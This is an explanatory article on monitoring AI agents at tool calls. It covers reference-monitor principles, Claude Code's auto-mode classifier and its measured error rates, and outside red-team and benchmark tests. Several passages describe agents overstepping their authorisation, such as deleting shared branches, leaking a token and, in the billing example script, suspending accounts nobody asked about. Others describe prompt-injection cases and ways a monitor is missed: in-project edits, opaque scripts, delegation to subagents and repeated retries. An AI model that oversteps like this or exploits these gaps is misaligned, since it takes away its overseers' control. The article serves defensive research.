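# Tool calls as the point where AI agents are inspected, and what makes that inspection harder

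## How a tool call works and why monitors are placed there

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it has finished its task. The model itself produces only text. To search a database, edit a file or pay out money, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, receives the call, runs it and returns the result. Because a call normally reaches the harness before it has any effect, many developers put a monitor there. A monitor is a rule set, a model or a person that inspects the agent's behaviour and can flag or block it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists monitoring and audit logs among the measures open to companies that deploy agents,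 along with the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's code can reach.

### The agent loop

Take a shop that uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for the money back. Refunds for lost orders are one of the example tools in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, and the loop around such a tool runs like this:

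1. The harness sends the model the customer's message together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which fixes what arguments the tool takes and of what type.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name `send_refund`, an amount of 45 euros and an account number. One reply may contain several calls.
3. The harness parses the reply, extracts the arguments and runs the shop's own refund code with them.
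4. The harness sends the model a new request, which contains the earlier messages, the tool call and the result.
5. The model replies with a further tool call, which the harness handles in the same way, or with a final answer to the customer.

The whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one session is the agent's trajectory.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that in this arrangement the model never runs anything on its own. The model receives the tool's schema and the result, but not the code that issues the refund. If it writes that the refund is on its way without calling the tool, no money moves. For some tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the operation on its own servers, and the shop's harness takes no part. Many tools reach a harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. In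 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an MCP tool's name includes the server it comes from, so a developer can write one rule for a single tool or for all of that server's tools.

### One refund in front of a monitor

The monitor runs after the model has written the call and before the harness executes it. It needs little information. In GitHub's toolkit for building agents, a check at this point receives the time, the working directory, the name of the tool and its arguments, and it can allow the call, deny it, or ask a person.

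Suppose the shop's rules allow refunds of up to 100 euros to the account that paid for the order, hold larger refunds for staff approval, and block payments to any other account. The 45-euro refund to the customer's own account passes, and the harness runs it. If the model had asked for 450 euros, the harness would have paused. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes such a pause. The software records an interruption instead of executing the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes the same run once someone has approved or rejected the call. Whether a call needs approval at all can also depend on its arguments. In sample code from OpenAI, an email needs a person's approval only if its subject line mentions a refund.

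Now suppose the amount is 45 euros but the shop has no record of the account number. The monitor blocks the call, and the model receives a refusal instead of a result. The model may have copied the wrong number, or it may have encountered a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads and meant to redirect it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads the model to request a database command that would delete a table of audit records. Developers have made progress against such attacks through training. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the success rate of prompt injections fell during that year, although tests still showed that defences were limited against sophisticated attackers.

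The shop's monitor compares an amount and an account number with the order, and the result is the same whether a mismatch comes from a slip, an injection or the model's own aim. This makes tool calls a useful place to check for people who work on AI control, the branch of safety research concerned with measures that should hold even if nobody can trust the model itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) devotes a chapter to control.

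Tool calls are also practical to monitor. Each request is a discrete object that a person can read and that the harness can log or decline to run. If all of an agent's actions must pass through one place, one monitor there can check them all. Monitoring need not slow the agent much either. AEGIS, a system built by Yuan and colleagues, intercepts calls in 14 agent frameworks and searches their arguments for 22 suspicious patterns. In their test, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

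Two rates describe how well a monitor judges tool calls. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. AEGIS flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition of a kind that attackers also use. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 harmless calls a day would be interrupted needlessly about twelve times a day. AEGIS also stopped all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques, but this is weak evidence that its false-negative rate is zero. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, a perfect score would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Yuan and colleagues also concede that their patterns may miss new kinds of attack.

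### Narrow and general tools

The refund example is easy partly because `send_refund` is a narrow tool. It does one thing and its two arguments have fixed meanings, so a short rule can cover every call an agent could make with it. A shell, the program that runs the commands a user types, is a general tool. Its single argument is a command, which might list the files in a folder, delete them, or start another program that does something else.

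Developers can narrow a tool further by having the application, rather than the model, fill in arguments the application already knows, as OpenAI advises. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, for example, the application can supply the order number. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also helps security. If the shop's code looks up the account that paid, the tool call no longer includes an account number, so the agent can't send the money to a stranger.

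Developers give agents a shell mainly because nobody can list in advance everything a programmer needs to do. OpenAI suggests, as a rough guide, offering a model fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn because accuracy suffers with more, and twenty narrow tools can't cover all of software development. The providers also train their models on general tools. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its particular formats for shell commands and file edits, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than a developer's custom equivalents. The tools that make an agent most capable are therefore often the ones whose calls are hardest to judge, especially when the agent submits a whole script as one action.

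### Checking beforehand and reviewing afterwards

A harness can inspect a call before it runs, or somebody can review the record later. Anthropic's toolkit for agent developers supports both through hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code that the harness calls at set moments. A hook that runs before the tool can allow the call, deny it, refer it to a person or defer it. A hook that runs after the tool can add information to the result or replace the output before the model sees it, but by then the tool has already acted, for example by issuing a refund. Yuan and colleagues argue for AEGIS on the grounds that the logging services many companies use can record a destructive command only after the agent has attempted it.

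Later review also has advantages. The reviewer sees what the action did as well as what the model requested, can read the call in the context of the whole trajectory, and does not delay the agent. Whether later review is enough depends on whether the action can be undone. A shop can try to reclaim a mistaken refund, but it cannot recall an email that contained another customer's data.

### The reference monitor and the four questions

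Computer scientists developed the idea of a compulsory checkpoint long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, considered how to secure a computer shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. Anderson's panel recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

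Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they could never be sure that it works correctly in every case. He then compared a contemporary commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system handled input and output for the program, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson was more hopeful about systems that only answer queries. He thought existing machines could support a secure one, provided that its builders were trustworthy and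 its users had no means of general programming. A tool such as `send_refund` differs from a shell in much the same way, because a shell allows general programming.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term complete mediation for the requirement that the system check every access to every object. They applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless it was explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in and may go unnoticed.

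With the agent in the place of the user and the tool call in the place of the access, these ideas carry over to agents fairly directly. They yield four questions about any monitor:

1. Does every action pass the monitor?
2. Can the agent alter the monitor or its record?
3. Can the monitor tell what the action will do?
4. Can the monitor stop the action in time?

Whether every action passes through the monitor often depends on configuration. Claude Code runs each call through a fixed series of steps, with hooks and deny rules near the beginning and the developer's own approval function at the end. Anthropic warns that a call approved by an allow rule never reaches that function. If a developer wrote the 100-euro limit into the function and also put `send_refund` on the list of allowed tools, the harness would never run the check for ordinary refunds. Moving the limit into a hook fixes this,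 because hooks run for approved calls too. OpenAI similarly warns that some checks in its own toolkit cover only the first agent in a chain or only the one that gives the final answer, and it advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. AEGIS does not protect against calls that an agent makes outside the software AEGIS instruments.

The question about altering the monitor extends Anderson's demand for a tamper-proof mechanism to cover the record as well. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why the record should be included. Some designers had suggested that a system could do without strong locks if it reliably recorded every break-in, just as a flimsy filing cabinet with a good padlock shows damage when someone forces it open. Saltzer and Schroeder replied that a clever attacker inside a computer can undo both the damage and the record of it. The planted command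 in Yuan and colleagues' example is such an attack, because it would delete audit records. AEGIS signs each log entry and links it to the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. This does not prevent tampering, but an auditor can detect it.

The two 1970s texts don't address whether the monitor can tell what an action will do, at least not in this form. A reference monitor decides whether a given user may write to a given file. The shop has already allowed its agent to issue refunds and needs to know whether this refund is proper. With a narrow tool, the monitor can usually tell from the arguments. The effect of a shell command or a script may be harder to see. A command to run a file called `cleanup.sh` shows the monitor the file name, but the effect depends on the file's contents, which the agent may have written an hour before. Anthropic's documentation gives an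 example in which a rule against writing to a certain folder blocks Claude's file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises, but not a script that opens the files itself. To block such scripts, Anthropic refers developers to enforcement by the operating system.

A short list of refund rules can meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small and fully testable. A monitor that interprets arbitrary shell commands often can't, because it is often itself a language model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, and nobody can verify a language model line by line. Its developers measure false-negative and false-positive rates instead. Anderson would have thought this a poor substitute for proof. He wrote that if a "tiger team" tested a system by trying to break in and failed, this would show only that the system's security was unknown.

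A check before execution can stop an action in time only if the harness waits for the answer. AEGIS suspends the agent completely for up to five minutes while a person decides. For sensitive security work, OpenAI recommends that the harness refuse the action if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable, which is an instance of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning is too late to stop that call and can at most prevent a later one.

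## A classifier that checks each action: Claude Code's auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code usually has to ask its user for permission before it changes a file, runs a shell command or goes online. Auto mode hands these decisions to another language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using isolated environments. On 14 August, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now started in auto mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, terminal sessions in version 2.1.283 or later start in auto mode on any plan unless someone has changed the settings. A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro,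 Max and Team plans from the following week.

Anthropic built auto mode because of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 97% by August. These figures don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This gap is only weak evidence that users paid less attention to permission requests, because a plan gives them more to object to. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

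An agent can do damage when its actions go unchecked. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes cases in which Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work in a code project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. An agent may also do damage because it makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, because of a prompt injection, or because the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. It tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, since it had examples of both.

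### Which calls reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without the classifier. So do calls that match a user's own allow rules, although auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let any program run, such as a blanket permission for Python.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without the classifier. Anthropic did not want to slow down routine coding, and developers can review such edits later through version control, the software that records every change to a project.
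3. All other calls go to the classifier. They include shell commands, web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project, and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take over part of the task.

A user's rules for denying a call or asking about it apply before the classifier does, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A company can therefore ban an action without relying on a model's judgement. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban commands that delete a folder and everything in it, according to Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026).

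Auto mode does not check every action, so it falls short of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Anthropic chose this deliberately, on the assumption that an edit inside the project is either harmless or easy to reverse.

The classifier checks the calls it receives in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a one-word verdict. If the filter passes the call, the harness runs it. If the filter flags the call, the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most calls pass the filter, so Anthropic pays for the slower reasoning only where it may matter. The second stage can overturn a block, but it can't catch a dangerous call that the filter passed.

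Both stages use the same long prompt, which contains more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review. The prompt then lists a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares it needs. By default the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted, but a company can add its own servers and services.

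The prompt tells the classifier to judge a call by its real effect, not its wording. The classifier treats several commands joined together as one action. When the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also decides what the user authorised. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

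### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's prose and tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user approved it earlier. Because the classifier does not rely on the agent's written reasoning, it would judge a call the same way if the model had concealed its reasons.

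Removing the tool results protects the classifier against prompt injection, because hostile text usually arrives in a file, a web page or the output of a command. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation". The classifier never reads the file, but it does read the call that sends the passwords to an outside address, and it can compare this call with what the user asked for. The agent still has to read tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and attaches a warning to any that look like an attempt to redirect the agent.

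Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives on its set of overeager actions. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, perhaps because the longer text contained more of the agent's own account of events. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design limits what the classifier can check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It also cannot independently verify who owns the job. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against injection.

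The design also gives great weight to what the user writes. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of several defences for agents, includes a test that put the request for a particular call in the user's own message. Auto mode allowed every call requested this way. Users would mostly want this, but they can also paste in a request without understanding it. Anthropic had limited the problem in August by adding what it calls hard denies, which are actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. One example is sending a company's code or secrets to an outside party. To go ahead with such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

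The block rules forbid the agent to alter its monitor by changing its own permission settings or switching off logging. But these rules are in the classifier's prompt, so they work only as well as the classifier applies them.

### Subagents and repeated denials

When Claude hands part of a task to a subagent, the subagent's calls go through the same three tiers. But in the subagent's session, Claude's instruction replaces the user's message, so any task would look as if the user had authorised it. If Claude decided on its own to delete a database and delegated the deletion, a classifier that read only that session would see a clear request to delete it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when Claude delegates a task, while it can still compare the task with what the user said, and the classifier can refuse the delegation.

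The classifier runs a second check when the subagent finishes, because an injection may have redirected the subagent partway through. This time it reviews everything the subagent did instead of a single call. If it finds something suspicious, the harness adds a warning before the results and passes them to the main agent. This check comes too late to stop the subagent's actions, but it can keep the main agent from relying on the results.

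When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs only one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the process.

### The March error rates

Anthropic published error rates for each stage on three sets of tool calls. All of them are the company's own measurements.

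| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees. If an agent made 1,000 such calls a day, all harmless, the filter alone would mistakenly block about 85 of them, and both stages together would block about 4. After twenty denials, the user has to go back to approving requests by hand. The agent would reach that limit after about 235 calls with the filter alone and about 5,000 with both stages.

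The reasoning stage achieves this by allowing calls that the filter had flagged, and some of those are dangerous. On the 52 overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, or 9 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to about 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of actions (3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs.

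Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier reads, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

The classifier missed 57 of the thousand synthetic leaks, which gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate, plausibly between roughly 4% and 7%. That precision applies only to the kinds of leaks Anthropic generated, such as passwords hidden in web addresses or code sent to an untrusted server.

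In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of each fix it found outweighed the benefits.

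A miss rate of this size also explains why Anthropic limits the number of denials. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one passed would be about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, but an agent with unlimited attempts has a clear advantage over a classifier that sometimes fails.

Customers' reports are harder to interpret. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Mistaken blocks could equally explain that figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Someone would have to examine the blocks at Gusto to learn how many were justified.

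Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do without auto mode. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Before it changed the default in August, Anthropic tried to find out how many people review carefully.

### How well people catch the same commands

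Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but didn't know on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue in Anthropic's data.

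Anthropic also found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, so 110 got past both. Testers caught about 5% of those 116, so adding one tester as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These numbers may not apply to all human review. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, and had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. The dangerous commands were also obvious, while auto mode's known weakness is judging consent in unclear cases. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, accepted the argument about approval fatigue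 but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

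This comparison measures what happened in actual work, but users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do the same, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked just as well as auto mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

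With auto mode, people check Claude's actions less often. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. This may be a small loss for a typical user, since the prompts caught so little in Anthropic's experiment. The loss is larger for a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

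### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find out which ones the classifier would miss. It then shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. In response, Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public or private and what unsaved work a command might discard. This partly reverses the decision to show the classifier only messages and tool calls, although the added information comes from the harness, not the agent.

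Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes attacks Anthropic had studied. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the reported changes imply it ended near 8%. Either way, most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic could not have tuned against. Since Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

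Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack on any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the comparable review mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the rate differed between text and screenshot tasks. OpenAI released a new version of that review mode shortly before Anthropic published the results, which could change the comparison.

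The absence of successful attacks is limited evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720. That left little for auto mode to stop. The 720 attempts were also repetitions of 72 scenarios, so the caution about AEGIS's perfect score applies here too. Zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could practise against the current system might do better.

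Willison asked for more independent confirmation of these results. Later in August, he relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of a prompt injection that succeeded against auto mode.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Four months before the default changed, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode on the kind of case that Anthropic found hardest. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how precisely the request named its target, how many things it could apply to, and whether the target belonged to a test system or to production. A user might write "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", or only that a stale job "could use attention". For each request, a fixed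 policy based on the owner, ticket number and system determined which targets the agent could act on. The agent had to leave everything else unchanged, including items with nearly identical names.

In simulated environments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected targets outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

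Two problems contributed to this figure. In 93 of the 253 actions, the agent edited a file inside the project, so the call fell into the second tier and the classifier never received it. Often the agent did this because it could not find the usual command and instead edited the simulated system's list of jobs or files, which was stored in the project folder. All 51 unpermitted edits of this kind went through. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool at hand, not trying to evade the check.

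The classifier also did poorly on the actions it received. It let through 64 of 91 unpermitted actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%), though some of those blocks were repeated attempts at the same command. The classifier was more cautious with production systems than with test systems, but not much better at telling permitted actions from unpermitted ones. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of permitted actions on test systems and 34.8% on production systems, while the share of unpermitted actions it let through fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

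Ji and colleagues warn against a direct comparison with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from ordinary work in which someone had noticed the agent going too far. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so a forbidden call looked almost the same as a permitted one. The simulated file deletions also account for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be about 64%.

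Still, the scenarios are plausible. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode should block includes deleting remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches" and canceling the wrong job after "cancel my job". In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unpermitted actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs.

The likely cause is that the classifier was designed not to read tool results. To know whether a job belongs to the user, it would need the list of jobs, which reaches the agent as a tool result. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies instead on how much a command affects, so that deleting one colleague's branch looks more routine than deleting ten branches. The classifier missed 94.4% of the unpermitted actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks.

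Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped unauthorised restarts in production. These results cover one model in April 2026. Another language model judged the actions and agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of 50. The information about repositories that Anthropic has since added might help with branches, but it would not show who owns a job.

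### Commands that do more than they appear to

Another difficulty is that the text of some commands, such as the earlier `cleanup.sh`, does not reveal what they do. Anthropic instructs the classifier in its prompt to examine scripts the agent wrote during the session, because their contents appear in earlier tool calls. If a script was already in the project, the agent sees its contents in a tool result, which the harness withholds from the classifier.

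In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks they built, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. On 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark where the danger is more often visible in the command, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval.

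These figures are not error rates for Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with one from OpenAI and used an agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash. They kept Claude Code's rules and two-stage procedure, so the experiment mainly tests the design, in particular the decision to judge a command by its text. A stricter check alone would not solve the problem. When they gave their own approver the full conversation but no information about the command's effects, harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

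Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads, and which network connections it attempts. A language model then receives a summary of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

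When Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in classifier with Caper and left the rest of Claude Code unchanged, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden behaviour and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Caper also blocked fewer of the harmless twins, 2.0% compared with 3.9% for auto mode. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide in their main setup, and the isolated run added about half a second for each command that Caper allowed.

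Caper can only restore what stays inside the copy. It can't recall a message that has left the machine, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network during these trial runs. They did not test Caper against attackers who knew about it, and a program that behaves well when it first runs may behave differently later.

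## Programs in place of single calls: code execution with MCP

A script like `cleanup.sh` is hard to monitor because one command sets off many actions. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer something similar as a standard way for models to use tools. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the model reads only the program's final output instead of requesting calls one at a time and reading each result.

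### From one call at a time to a program

The idea dates from at least 2024, when Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that agents write all their actions as Python code. Many agents at the time wrote each action as text in a fixed format or as JSON, a common notation for structured data, and each action typically called one tool. A Python action can pass the output of one tool to another, repeat a step for every item in a list, and choose between steps with an if-statement. It can also use existing Python packages, so developers don't have to build a tool for every purpose.

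Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them with code and 53.7% with text actions, and it averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text. The gains from code were smaller when each action could contain only one tool call, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining calls.

In November 2025, Anthropic proposed the same approach for MCP, because developers had begun to connect agents to hundreds or thousands of tools. Most harnesses put every tool's definition and every call's result into the model's context, the text the model reads before it replies. In Anthropic's example, an agent fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a record in a sales database. With separate calls, the model reads the transcript as the result of the first call and writes it out again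 as an argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text.

In Anthropic's alternative, each tool is a small code file in a folder. The agent opens the files it needs and writes a program that moves the transcript directly from one tool to the other. Anthropic reports that token use in its example falls from 150,000 to 2,000.

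Anthropic attributes this drop to loading only the tool definitions the task requires, which a developer can do without programs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search tool that finds definitions on demand. In an example with more than fifty tools, it cuts the tokens used before work begins from about 77,000 to 8,700, and the model still makes its calls one at a time. A developer can therefore get much of the saving without changing what a monitor sees.

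The same post introduced programmatic tool calling, in which Claude writes a Python script that calls the developer's tools. On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. It can also save time, because each round trip requires another run of the model, which takes between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds. According to *Programmatic Tool Calling* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's version uses JavaScript and arrived with GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026.

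The benefit depends on the task. *Programmatic tool calling*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, reports the company's own measurements. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, billed input tokens fell by about 38% with no loss of accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

### One task done both ways

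Suppose the shop also sells to businesses on credit. Its billing system holds 1,000 accounts, 37 of which are overdue. An employee asks the agent to find the overdue accounts and send each a reminder. The agent has three tools: `list_accounts`, `send_reminder` and `suspend_account`.

With separate calls, the agent first calls `list_accounts`, and the harness puts all 1,000 rows into the model's context, which takes 50,000 tokens at 50 tokens a row. The model picks out the accounts whose due date has passed and writes 37 calls to `send_reminder`, each with an account number and an amount. Including the first call and the final answer, the model runs 39 times if it writes one call per reply, but only three times if it puts all the reminders into one reply. A script therefore saves much less time when the model would have grouped its calls anyway.

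With programmatic tool calling, the model might write this script, shown here in simplified form:

```
accounts = await list_accounts()
sent = 0
for a in accounts:
    days_late = (today - a["due"]).days
    if a["owed"] > 0 and days_late > 90:
        await suspend_account(a["id"])
    elif a["owed"] > 0 and days_late > 0:
        await send_reminder(a["id"], a["owed"])
        sent += 1
print(sent, "reminders sent")
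```

The model runs once to write the script and once to report that it sent 37 reminders, and it never reads the rows. The agent also added a step the employee didn't ask for, suspending accounts more than 90 days late, which is the kind of overeager behaviour described in Anthropic's incident log.

What a monitor sees depends on how the script reaches the tools. The script may send each call through the harness, or the agent may save the script as `remind.py` and run it with a single shell command, in which case the script contacts the billing system directly.

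| | Separate calls | Script whose calls return to the harness | Script run as one shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 rows | In the trajectory | In the harness, but not in the model's context | Only inside the running script |
| The rule for choosing accounts | Visible only if the model writes it down | In the script | In the script, if the monitor has the file |
| Account and amount for each reminder | In 37 calls | In 37 calls | Not visible beforehand |
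| The suspension step | Visible if the agent requests a suspension | In the script, and as a call if it runs | In the script, if the monitor has the file |
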